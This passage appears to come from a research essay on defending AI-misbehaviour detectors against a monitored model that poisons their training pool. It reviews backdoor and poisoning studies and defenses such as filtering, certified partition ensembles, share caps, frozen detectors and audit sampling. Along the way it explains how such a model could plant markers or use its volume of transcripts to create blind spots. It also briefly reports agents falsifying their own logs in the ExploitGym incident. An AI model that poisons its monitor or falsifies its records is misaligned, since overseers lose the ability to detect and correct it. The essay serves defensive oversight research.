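Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers build text-classifier detectors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

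The added clean examples were ordinary harmless instructions. For each poisoned example, the training data also contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusal examples are the most relevant to the backdoor, and they increased along with the poisoned examples, so the experiment does not show what would happen if they greatly outnumbered the poisoned ones.

Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters probably depends on whether the clean data contradicts them. In the log-file example, honest transcripts contradict the false labels, so adding more honest transcripts helps. In the language-model experiments, no clean example showed the trigger followed by normal behavior. Similarly, a million more benign transcripts about tax software would do little to correct a detector's mistake about deleted logs or an unusual marker.

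The length of training probably also matters. Souly and colleagues trained longer on larger datasets, so each model encountered the same number of poisoned documents. FixMatch instead draws examples from the pool for a set number of steps. With Sohn and colleagues' batch sizes, the 200,000 steps in Shejwalkar and colleagues' main experiments draw about 90 million unlabeled images, counting repeats. That is about 1,800 draws per image in a pool of 50,000. In a pool of a million, it would be about 90, so the model would train on the same 100 poisoned images one-twentieth as often.

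Carlini's results are consistent with this. The attacker's 0.1% share was about 12 times as many images on SVHN as on CIFAR-10, but the attack on FixMatch succeeded equally often on both. The datasets also differ in other ways.

Repetition can partly replace variety. Carlini found that adding the same image twice worked better than adding it once. When Shejwalkar and colleagues filled their 0.2% share with copies of fewer images, success on CIFAR-10 rose by 2.8 points with UDA and 1.2 points with FlexMatch. A monitored model naturally repeats the same patterns across transcripts, so its lack of variety may not limit its influence much.

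The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviors, and further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. According to Anthropic, earlier work found that more complex backdoors, such as those that bypass safety training, are harder to plant. The attacker in these experiments also wrote the wrong behavior directly into the training data, whereas a monitored model would have to rely on pseudo-labels.

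### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Adding clean data can even make an attack work better. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model instructed to always answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists from the same model without the German instruction, written for other users or for no named user, the student answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, but not if it mentioned other names.

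The extra training steps cannot explain the change, because training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and fell to zero when all were.

The same thing happened in a small image classifier, which is a closer parallel to a detector. The poisoned images were 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labeled "7". Clarke and colleagues tested the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training, and the classifier called 9.8% of them "7". Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised that figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

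The explanation Clarke and colleagues propose is that the poisoned data alone leaves the cause of the unusual behavior unclear. Every poisoned list involves both a number task and the name Michael, and the model attributes the German to the task. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In a simple regression model of this idea, the fraction of the behavior that the trigger brings out is

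$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a close match. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger. (This $c$ has nothing to do with the expansion factor above.)

With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 250 poisoned examples, $L$ cannot exceed 0.14, however much clean data the developer adds, so the number of poisoned examples must still reach some minimum. In the German experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the student began to learn the behavior at about 500 poisoned lists.

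Clean data does not always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it weakened attacks, including an attack on human preference data that failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. In their own experiments, the rate fell again once there was so much clean data that a training batch contained less than one poisoned example on average.

A detector could meet the conditions for this effect by accident if its benign examples come from the monitored model and its harmful ones come from other models. The more closely the two sets match in task, the less the task predicts the label, which leaves the monitored model's habits as the remaining clue. Clarke and colleagues did not test such a detector. Their results suggest that training on a suspicious batch of transcripts alone is not enough to clear it, because its effect may appear only in combination with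 other data.

### Thresholds for two pool sizes

The table converts three of these figures into counts for a pool the size of CIFAR-10 and for one with a million outputs.

| Amount of influence | Pool of 50,000 | Pool of 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 0.1% share | 50 examples | 1,000 examples |
| A fixed 250 examples | 0.5% of the pool | 0.025% of the pool |
| Enough mislabeled cases to balance a behavior with a frequency of 0.01% | 5 examples | 100 examples |

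In a pool of 250,000 transcripts, a threshold of 0.1% and a threshold of 250 examples are the same. In a larger pool, the fixed threshold is easier for an attacker to reach, and the gap widens as the developer collects more transcripts. If only the share matters, an outsider has to supply more examples as the pool grows. This doesn't protect against a monitored model, because its contribution grows with the pool.

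A monitored model that writes most of the pool could exceed every figure in the table many times over by volume alone. But the 0.1% share comes from images an attacker placed carefully, the 250 documents contained the unwanted behavior in full, and the third row assumes the cases are already mislabeled. A model that has to do useful work and has little information about its detector might need far more examples, or might fail no matter how many it produces.

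No study appears to have measured how much influence a model needs to create a blind spot in a detector trained on its outputs. To find out, researchers would have to enlarge the pool of unlabeled data twice, once with the number of misleading examples held constant and once with their share held constant. They would also have to measure detection separately for each kind of misbehavior, because a detector could develop a blind spot for one kind with almost no change in its overall accuracy.

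## Cleaning the unlabeled data and training robustly

A developer can respond to poisoning by finding and removing the poisoned examples, or by training in a way that limits the effect of a few of them. Some of these defenses depend more than others on most of the pool being unpoisoned, and a monitored model may poison too much of it for that to hold.

### Screening by content

The simplest precaution is to have a judge read the pool and discard anything harmful. This is worth doing if the developer plans to treat the rest as benign, but any kind of misconduct the judge misses stays in the pool labeled benign.

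Screening does even less against a planted marker, because the marked transcripts record honest work. The judge checks each example for harm, but the damage depends on what a detector learns from many examples together. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports poisoned text that survived 11 defenses applied to the data, and recommends also examining the trained model and its internals. Both studies concern models that generate text, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors.

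A developer can also screen for suspicious arrangements of examples. Carlini found blended images by searching for sets of three that lie on a straight line in pixel space, which took under ten minutes on one graphics processor. A second method grouped similar images and deleted the largest group, which held the poison. Both methods need a useful measure of distance between examples. An attacker could defeat the grouping by shifting the images slightly or changing their colors, and the straight-line search misses chains of images made with an image generator. In a pool of transcripts, deleting the largest group would probably remove the monitored model's most common type of work.

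### Watching labels spread during training

Carlini's main defense ignores what the examples look like and searches the training record for the one-after-another changes of a poisoned chain. An ordinary image gets its label under the influence of many others, so it seldom follows a few neighbors that closely. The defense has five steps:

1. After every epoch, record the classifier's prediction for each unlabeled example.
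2. Calculate how much each prediction changed from one epoch to the next.
3. For each pair of examples, measure how closely the second one's changes repeat the first one's changes an epoch later.
4. For each example, average this measure over its five closest matches.
5. Remove the examples with extremely close matches, then train again without them.

For a run of $K$ epochs, numbered from 0, the measure in the third step is

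$$\text{Influence}(u_i, u_j) = \big\lVert \mu_i^{(0,\,K-2)} - \mu_j^{(1,\,K-1)} \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_i^{(a,b)}$ lists the changes in the prediction for example $u_i$ from epoch $a$ to epoch $b$, followed by the prediction at epoch $b$. Despite the name, a small value means a strong influence.

Suppose a detector gives three transcripts these probabilities of being benign:

| Transcript | Epoch 0 | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
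| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A rises by 0.4 twice, and B does the same one epoch later, so the value for A and B is 0. C's later changes are 0.1 and 0.5. The squared differences between these and A's changes add up to 0.10, or 0.20 after also counting the probability of misbehavior. All three transcripts end at 0.9, so the final predictions alone would not distinguish B from C.

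The filter separated poisoned from clean images perfectly in every task where the attack had succeeded. In one FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with 0.2% of the data poisoned, clean images had an average score of about 0.02, while every poisoned image scored below 0.0002. When the attack had failed, the filter still caught all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. Removing those clean images did not significantly change accuracy. The main drawback is a second training run, which doubles the training time.

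Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute in a large pool. A pool of 50,000 examples has about 1.25 billion pairs, and a pool of a million has about 500 billion. A developer would need a shortcut, such as comparing only transcripts with similar activations. Many language-model classifiers also train for only a few epochs, which would leave a much shorter record than an image classifier leaves. A detector that retrains weekly could rescore old transcripts each week and use those scores instead.

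This filter might flag a monitored model's honest work as poison. The clean images that came closest to being false positives were near-duplicates of one another, whose predicted labels naturally change together. Near-duplicates are uncommon in a photo collection, but a coding agent may write thousands of almost identical status reports, so the false positive rate would probably be well above 0.1%.

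Deleting surplus copies of a routine report would do little harm, but deleting a whole group could do more harm, because the same misconduct repeated across many runs would also form a tightly linked group. If hundreds of agents found the same exploit in one week, the filter might remove the evidence the detector most needed. A developer could keep a few transcripts from each flagged group and have people check them.

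The filter could also miss poison. It flags examples that mostly influence one another, but a habit that appears throughout the model's work would connect the misleading transcripts to everything else. Benign transcripts marked to create a backdoor may also escape, because each gets its label mainly from its ordinary content. Carlini did not study backdoors, and expects future attacks to defeat the filter.

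### Blurring, ruling out and mixing

Backdoor Invalidator, the defense in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, tries to stop a classifier from learning a marker even when the marked examples stay in the pool. It lowered the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8% on image classifiers. Its three parts differ in how well they would work on transcripts.

The first part blurs every image before training. Successful markers in semi-supervised learning often resemble fine, repeated noise, and blurring removes that noise but leaves larger shapes. The closest counterpart for text is paraphrasing. It weakened Gupta and Krishna's backdoor but did not eliminate it, and it may preserve a habit such as always listing risks before results.

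The second part uses complementary labels, which name a class the image does not belong to. For an image of a bird, the classifier learns "this is not a horse" and "this is not a truck" instead of "this is a bird". It takes longer to connect a marker with the absence of nine classes than with the presence of one, so the classifier may learn what birds look like first. The method also assigns fewer of these labels early in training, when the classifier's guesses are least reliable.

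This part would be of little use to a detector with only two answers, because "not misbehavior" means "benign". The formula gives the same result. The method uses a matrix $Q$, whose entry $Q_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ gets the label "not class $j$". With two classes,

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which only swaps the two probabilities, so the loss for "not misbehavior" equals the ordinary loss for "benign". A detector that distinguishes many kinds of misconduct and many kinds of benign work might keep some of the protection.

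The third part mixes each confidently labeled example from the pool, $x_u$, with an example from the seed set, $x_l$:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda' x_l + (1-\lambda')\,x_u, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda' y_l + (1-\lambda')\,\hat{y}_u, \qquad \lambda' \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $y_l$ is the trusted label and $\hat{y}_u$ is the pseudo-label. If a marked picture of a bird makes up a quarter of the mixture and a picture of a horse makes up the rest, the marker appears with a label that is three-quarters "horse". Over many mixtures, the marker becomes associated with every class.

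Mixing could carry over to a probe, because a developer can average the activations of two transcripts even though their words can't be averaged. Its effect would depend on the balance of the seed set. Suppose trusted examples always contribute three-quarters of a mixture. If half of them are harmful, mixtures that include a marked benign transcript have an average label of 62.5% benign. If only 5% are harmful, the average is about 96%, and the marker remains a strong sign of benign behavior. The developer should therefore choose harmful examples for mixing much more often than they occur in traffic.

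The table gives results against Shejwalkar and colleagues' grid marker, with FixMatch as the learning method.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.8% | 94.2% | 91.8% | 71.1% |
| Blurring only | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.2% | 59.4% |
| Complementary labels only | 1.2% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| Mixing only | 26.7% | 93.9% | 53.8% | 70.4% |
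| Blurring and mixing | 5.7% | 93.1% | 12.4% | 65.9% |
| Blurring and complementary labels | 0.4% | 84.1% | 0.3% | 51.3% |
| All three | 2.5% | 93.4% | 3.2% | 65.4% |

Mixing would be the easiest part to apply to a two-class detector, but it was the weakest when used alone. It did better with ten classes than with a hundred, which is mildly encouraging for a detector with two. The comparison doesn't include complementary labels combined with mixing but not blurring, which a text detector with many categories would use.

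The researchers tested five existing attacks, only two of which succeeded more than about 36% of the time against an undefended classifier. An attacker who knew about the blurring could choose a coarser marker. Mixing also relies on the seed set lacking the marker. If the monitored model wrote the seed set's benign examples, its habits would appear in both parts of many mixtures, so mixing would dilute them less.

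### Fine-tuning on clean data

If a classifier may have learned something false, a developer can train it further on trusted data to try to overwrite the error. Carlini considers this a poor fit for semi-supervised learning because this further training needs a large clean dataset, and a developer who had one would have little reason to use unlabeled data.

The tests in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* support this judgment for backdoors. Across four image datasets and two effective markers, attack success ranged from 85% to 97% before fine-tuning and from 77% to 95% after it. Fine-tuning also often reduced accuracy on clean images, for example from 94.2% to 90.7% on CIFAR-10 with the grid marker. Three other repair methods from supervised learning left attack success at 45% or higher.

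Clean images without the marker don't contradict what a model has learned about the marker. Similarly, a seed set with no examples of a certain kind of sabotage can't correct a detector that lets that sabotage through. This limitation doesn't depend on how much of the pool the monitored model writes. Fine-tuning would work best after the developer has found the blind spot and collected trusted examples of it, including harmful transcripts in the monitored model's usual style.

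### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the result. Its original purpose is to keep a trained model from revealing personal data. A common method limits the size of each example's contribution to a training step and then adds random noise. If two datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ by one example, the strictest form of the guarantee is

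$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S],$$

where $M$ is the randomized training procedure and $S$ is any set of possible trained classifiers, such as those that pass a certain act of sabotage. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection.

If the datasets differ by $k$ examples, the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 1$ and that training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a detector that misses the sabotage. With three poisoned examples, the chance is at most 20%, and with four it is at most 55%. With five, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Carlini rejects this defense because the guarantee weakens exponentially and so protects only against attacks with fewer than about three to five examples. Carlini's smallest attacks used 50 examples.

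A monitored model may write hundreds of thousands of examples. If the developer treated them all as a single contribution, private training would make the detector come out nearly the same with or without them, so training on them would be pointless. Private training also limits the influence of honest examples, so applying it to the whole dataset would restrict what a detector could learn from a single trusted case of rare misconduct. Applying it only to the unlabeled pool would avoid that problem.

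Private training may still work better in practice than its guarantee suggests, because the noise could hide a faint pattern. But private training is meant to preserve patterns that repeat across thousands of transcripts.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defense with a guarantee for each verdict. The developer divides the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and uses the most common answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding or deleting one example changes only one part and at most one classifier's vote.

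Suppose 50 detectors judge a transcript, with 38 voting "misbehavior" and 12 "benign", and a tie counts as "misbehavior". In the worst case, each poisoned example controls one detector and reverses its vote, which reduces the lead by two. After 13 examples the vote is 25 to 25 and the verdict stands, but a fourteenth could change it. The general formula is

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

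where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. If ties go to the runner-up, the developer first subtracts one from the lead. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition. No verdict can have a guarantee larger than half the number of detectors.

The guarantee also applies when the training data may already be poisoned. If the data contains up to 13 poisoned examples, an ensemble that votes 38 to 12 still gives the verdict it would have given without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the marker would not fool an ensemble trained on clean data.

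Splitting the training data into more parts allows larger guarantees but leaves less data for each classifier. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi got 70% accuracy with 50 parts, and at least half of the test images had correct predictions that adding or deleting nine training images could not change. Nine images are about 0.02% of the training data, well below the 50 that Carlini needed. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee fell to five images. On handwritten digits, which are simpler, accuracy was 96% and the guarantee covered 448 changes.

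Levine and Feizi also designed a semi-supervised version, in which every classifier uses the whole unlabeled pool but only its own part of the labels. On CIFAR-10, it tolerated 392 wrong labels at 89% accuracy. However, it assumes that the unlabeled data is trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a monitored model that poisons that data. For that, a developer would need to give every detector the full seed set but only its own part of the pool. The proof would still hold as long as each detector assigned its own pseudo-labels. If one detector labeled the whole pool, a single poisoned example could affect every vote.

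### Certified training on text

Recent work suggests that pretrained language models suit this approach better than image classifiers trained from scratch. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of agents using software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples (0.5% of the data) to make the ensemble of these copies call a different tool. The maximum possible is 250. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

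Each copy trained on only 100 examples, which was enough because the model had already learned a great deal. This fits *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), which proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones proportional to $N/n$, and no more. If the conjecture is true, splitting the data and voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided the developer starts from the most data-efficient learner.

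The conjecture also suggests why detection of rare misconduct is hard to protect. Suppose the pool contains 100 cases of one kind of misconduct, correctly labeled, and the seed set contains none. If the developer divides the pool into 500 parts at random, about 82% of the detectors get no cases. The others cannot outvote them, so the ensemble may miss this kind of misconduct even though nobody poisoned the data.

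Running many models also takes a lot of computation. Ghitu and Wicker's ensemble took 150 seconds per response on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all the copies in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each copy made the ensemble about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

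Activation probes would largely avoid this cost because they can all read the same activations. By Kramár and colleagues' figures, 500 probes would cost less than 5% as much as one Gemini judge. Nobody appears to have tried this with probes that learn from their own labels.

The guarantee becomes useless when the monitored model produces many misleading transcripts. If 1% of a million transcripts are misleading, there are 10,000 of them, or about 200 in each of 50 parts. All 50 detectors could then learn the same error, so even a unanimous vote would not show that they were right.

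Splitting the data may still help even when it provides no guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a set of human preference data and compared one model trained on all of it with 20 models trained on separate parts. In the worst case for the single model, the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% with that model to 5.7% with the 20 models. The rate fell in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four topics and two settings for how randomly the models write.

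Each of the 20 models still had about 10% poisoned data, but only a twentieth as many poisoned examples. If the number of examples matters more than the share, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, this reduction could explain much of the benefit. A monitored model that writes many transcripts could still supply enough poisoned examples for every part. The developer might get better results by dividing the pool according to which model wrote each transcript, so that one model's habits affected only one detector's vote. Each detector would then train on less varied examples, which could make it less accurate.

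Later methods give less pessimistic guarantees. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) use each example in several overlapping training sets and prove stronger protection than the original method. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) examines the networks themselves instead of assuming that one bad example can always reverse a vote. Its guarantees cover wrong labels but not poisoned unlabeled text.

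### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

The guarantees for a split dataset apply to a single round of training, but an attacker can respond to each new version of a detector that retrains every week. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much damage such an attacker can do to a simple classifier. At each step, the attacker has a fixed probability of supplying the next example and can choose it after seeing the classifier's entire training history.

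Let $\theta$ be the classifier's current weights, $\theta'$ its weights after the next example, and $\ell(\theta)$ the damage the attacker wants to maximize. Suppose someone finds a function $\lambda$ and a number $C$ such that, for all possible weights and every example the attacker may choose,

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) + \ell(\theta) \le C.$$

When this inequality is added up over many steps, nearly all the $\lambda$ terms cancel, because each step starts from the weights where the last one ended. The long-run average damage is therefore at most $C$, whatever strategy the attacker uses. Bose and colleagues search for the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest bound, then adjust the training to balance this bound against accuracy on clean data. One of their tools is regularization, which shrinks the weights a little at every step so that the effect of old poison fades.

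They could calculate the bound only for averages and linear classifiers. Linear classifiers include the simplest activation probes. One of their experiments used a model similar to a probe, a linear model that scores the helpfulness of answers from the internal features of BERT, an older language model. In tests on images with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, three types of attack always did less damage than the bound allowed.

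The calculation assumes that all other examples come from a fixed, honest source whose labels do not depend on the classifier. Self-training breaks this assumption because a poisoned detector also mislabels honest transcripts. A probe trained on a separate judge's labels fits the assumption better, although the monitored model could still supply far more than 5% of the examples.

In their image experiments, Bose and colleagues measured damage on ordinary data, but the formula allows any set of target examples. This is especially useful for finding blind spots, because a developer could use staged examples to calculate a separate bound for each known kind of misconduct instead of relying on an average that hides the rare ones.

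## Limiting the model's influence through pipeline design

Most defenses that clean the pool or use robust training are weaker when one model wrote most of the data. A developer can limit that model's influence directly by controlling how much of the pool it supplies, how long trusted examples stay in training, and what information about the process reaches the model. These measures work even if nobody can recognize a poisoned transcript, but they usually make the detector less accurate or slower to adapt.

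### A cap on each model's share

Suppose a developer has $o$ transcripts from other sources and wants the monitored model to supply at most a fraction $v$ of the pool. The pool can then include at most

$$m = \frac{v}{1-v}\,o$$

transcripts from the monitored model. With 100,000 transcripts from elsewhere and a cap of 5%, that is 5,263. A developer with a million transcripts from the monitored model would have to leave out more than 99% of them, or keep them all and reduce their combined weight in training to 5%.

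For an anomaly detector, the cap restores the limit on displacement, as long as the other 95% of the data doesn't also drift. The cap helps less if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and 5,263 is about 20 times that. A developer worried about backdoors would also need to limit the number of examples.

The cap also removes data that the detector needs. Alfano and colleagues' probe was much weaker on deployment traffic than on staged attacks, and it improved as its training set grew. Discarding deployment transcripts would probably hurt its performance most on deployment traffic, where it was already weaker.

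If a cap applies to each version of a model separately, the versions together can easily exceed it by accident. Five successive versions that behave the same way, each limited to 5%, could together supply 25% of the pool. The cap should therefore apply to the whole model family, including models trained on its outputs.

This requires a reliable record of who wrote each transcript. The system that runs the model should create that record, because agents sometimes falsify their own logs, as some did in the ExploitGym incident. METR argues that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as security-critical infrastructure.

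Adding data from other models lets a developer keep more of the monitored model's transcripts under the same cap. However, other models use different tools and make different mistakes, so the detector may learn less from their transcripts about the model it monitors. Those transcripts should also make up the same proportion of the benign and harmful examples, so that which model produced a transcript does not predict its label.

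### Trusted examples that never expire

A detector trained on a fixed-length window of recent data will eventually have no training examples from before an attack began. The developer can prevent this by keeping trusted examples permanently and letting only the unlabeled ones expire.

The centroid detector shows how much this helps. Suppose its center is a weighted average, with weight $w$ on a permanent set of trusted benign examples and the rest on a moving window that the monitored model writes entirely. In the worst case, every new transcript lies at the edge of the normal region, one radius ahead of the center. If the window's average has moved $M$ radii, the center has moved $(1-w)M$. The window stops moving when its average has caught up with the newest transcripts, at $M = (1-w)M + 1$. This gives $M = 1/w$, so the center can move at most

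$$D = \frac{1-w}{w}$$

radii. Without trusted examples, there is no limit. This is the same formula that Kloft and Laskov derived for an attacker who supplies a share $1-w$ of the traffic. Here the trusted examples hold the center back, as ordinary traffic did in their analysis, but the monitored model cannot change them.

The trusted examples also limit the center's movement when normal behavior really changes. The table's last column is for the case where ordinary transcripts shift by one radius and the detector keeps accepting them.

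| Weight on trusted examples | Farthest the model can push the center | Movement after a real shift of one radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 radius | 0.5 radii |
| 80% | 0.25 radii | 0.2 radii |
| 95% | 0.053 radii | 0.05 radii |

The two columns almost match at high weights, so a detector this resistant to a push hardly adapts. The developer would have to keep adding newly checked examples, which takes people's time.

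Permanent examples in a classifier's training data mainly preserve its ability to detect the kinds of misconduct they show, and do little to help it detect new kinds of sabotage.

### Hiding the seed set and the schedule

A model that doesn't know which examples have trusted labels has a harder time choosing where to place its own examples. When Carlini's simulated attacker worked without the seed set, the attack produced the intended label only half the time, even with ten times as much poison. Keeping secret the retraining dates and which transcripts enter the pool would also make it harder for a model to time its influence.

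But Kloft and Laskov warn against relying too heavily on secrecy, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. The principle allows a secret key, and a seed set is somewhat like one. However, developers can replace a leaked key in seconds, while trusted examples of serious misconduct may take months to collect. A model might also guess much of the seed set from published descriptions of what developers consider misconduct.

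An AI company may find it difficult to keep the seed set from the model. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that developers increasingly use AI agents for safety research and model training. An agent asked to fix the detector's training code could read the seed set. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep agents away from that code and data, which would slow the work.

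The detector's verdicts can also reveal information to the monitored model. If they affect the model's rewards during training, it may learn to avoid whatever the detector flags without ever seeing the detector. Anthropic reports that it modified a new classifier for its training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

Secrecy does nothing about accidental blind spots. It also makes it harder for outside researchers to check whether the seed set is any good.

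### A frozen detector beside the new one

A developer can freeze an earlier version of the detector and run it alongside the current one. Later transcripts can't influence the frozen version. If the current detector begins to miss misconduct that the frozen one detects, their outputs will start to differ.

The frozen detector should be trained before the unlabeled pool has much influence, ideally on the seed set alone. Otherwise it may already have the blind spot. Building it on a different base model would also reduce the chance that the two detectors share weaknesses.

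The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when either detector does. If each has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate is at most 0.2%. As ordinary behavior changes, though, the frozen detector may raise more false alarms. The developer could then have people review only a sample of the transcripts that the frozen detector flags and the new one passes.

Freezing is harder for an activation probe because a new version of the monitored model has different internal states, which the old probe may misclassify. The developer could also keep the old model and run new transcripts through it, but the extra compute would remove much of the probe's efficiency advantage.

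### Rejecting data that makes the detector worse

A developer can measure the effect of training on an example instead of judging the example by its appearance. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed such a test, called "reject on negative impact", for SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter.

The test measures the effect of each new message in four steps:

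1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the initial training pool.
2. Train the filter twice, once on the 20 messages and once on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the 50 validation messages.
4. Repeat this five times and reject the new message if the average harm is large.

The researchers first tried it on a dictionary attack. The attacker sends spam containing a huge number of ordinary words, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. The messages really are spam, so the attack works even when every label is correct.

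Across 15 repetitions of seven versions of the attack, the test caught every attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message made the filter misjudge an average of at least 6.8 more of the about 25 legitimate emails in a validation set. Ordinary spam messages each caused an average of at most 4.4 additional errors of this kind. Nelson and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

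The effect is visible because the training sets are tiny. One message among 21 is almost 5% of the data, while one among a million would have no measurable effect. The method would also take a lot of compute for a large pool, because each candidate requires ten training runs. That may be feasible for a simple probe but not for a fine-tuned language model. A developer could test whole batches instead, such as one month of transcripts from one model version.

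The test failed against a focused attack, which aims to block a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attack messages contain words likely to appear in that email. They hardly affect the validation messages, so the test could not distinguish them from ordinary spam.

A detector's blind spot could go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the trusted test set holds 1,000 harmful transcripts, five of which show one rare kind of sabotage. After training on a new batch, the detector misses all five, which it used to catch, but catches 12 others that it used to miss. The overall detection rate rises by 0.7 percentage points, so the developer accepts the batch. Scoring each kind of misconduct separately would reveal the problem. But if the test set contained no examples of that sabotage, or none with the marker that triggers a backdoor, no method of scoring would reveal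 it.

### How many outputs people have to check

Random audits can find misconduct that the test set lacks. If a behavior makes up a fraction $p$ of outputs, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen outputs contain no case of it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, this has to be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Frequency of the behavior | Outputs to label |
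| --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 70 million | About 210 million |

The last row roughly matches the frequency of the incidents Anthropic found in its own transcripts. Random audits by people are useless at that rate.

Labeling 2,995 outputs at five minutes per transcript takes about 250 hours. Long agent runs would take much longer to label, since Anthropic reports that each run in its incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

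These numbers assume that reviewers recognize every case they read. If they recognize only half, they need to read 5,990 outputs for a 95% chance of finding one case of a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of outputs. One case may also be too few for retraining. For a 95% chance of finding at least ten, reviewers who recognize every case would need to read about 15,700 outputs.

The developer also has to sample from all the traffic. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The search left out other transcripts in which the model also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed these, which contained the fourth incident, only while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

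A frozen detector could greatly reduce the number of transcripts that auditors need to read. Suppose a million transcripts contain 1,000 cases of one kind of misconduct, and the new detector has learned to pass them all. The frozen detector flags 10,000 transcripts that the new one passes, including 600 of these cases. To have a 95% chance of finding a case, auditors would need to read only 49 transcripts chosen at random from those 10,000, instead of 2,995 chosen at random from the full million. Finding misconduct that neither detector flags would still require the larger sample.

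An audit cannot detect behavior that has not yet appeared, however large the sample. If an audit of 2,995 outputs finds nothing, the behavior was probably rarer than 0.1% during the period audited. The model might still start misbehaving next month, when it gets a new tool or a different kind of task. Poisoning makes this limitation worse because the poisoned transcripts can be benign and correctly labeled. An audit would find nothing wrong with them, even while a detector was learning a backdoor marker from them.

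Reviewing only what the detector flags takes much less work, but it cannot reveal what the detector misses. If the detector flags 1,000 transcripts out of a million and passes 100 cases of sabotage, all 100 are among the 999,000 that nobody reads.

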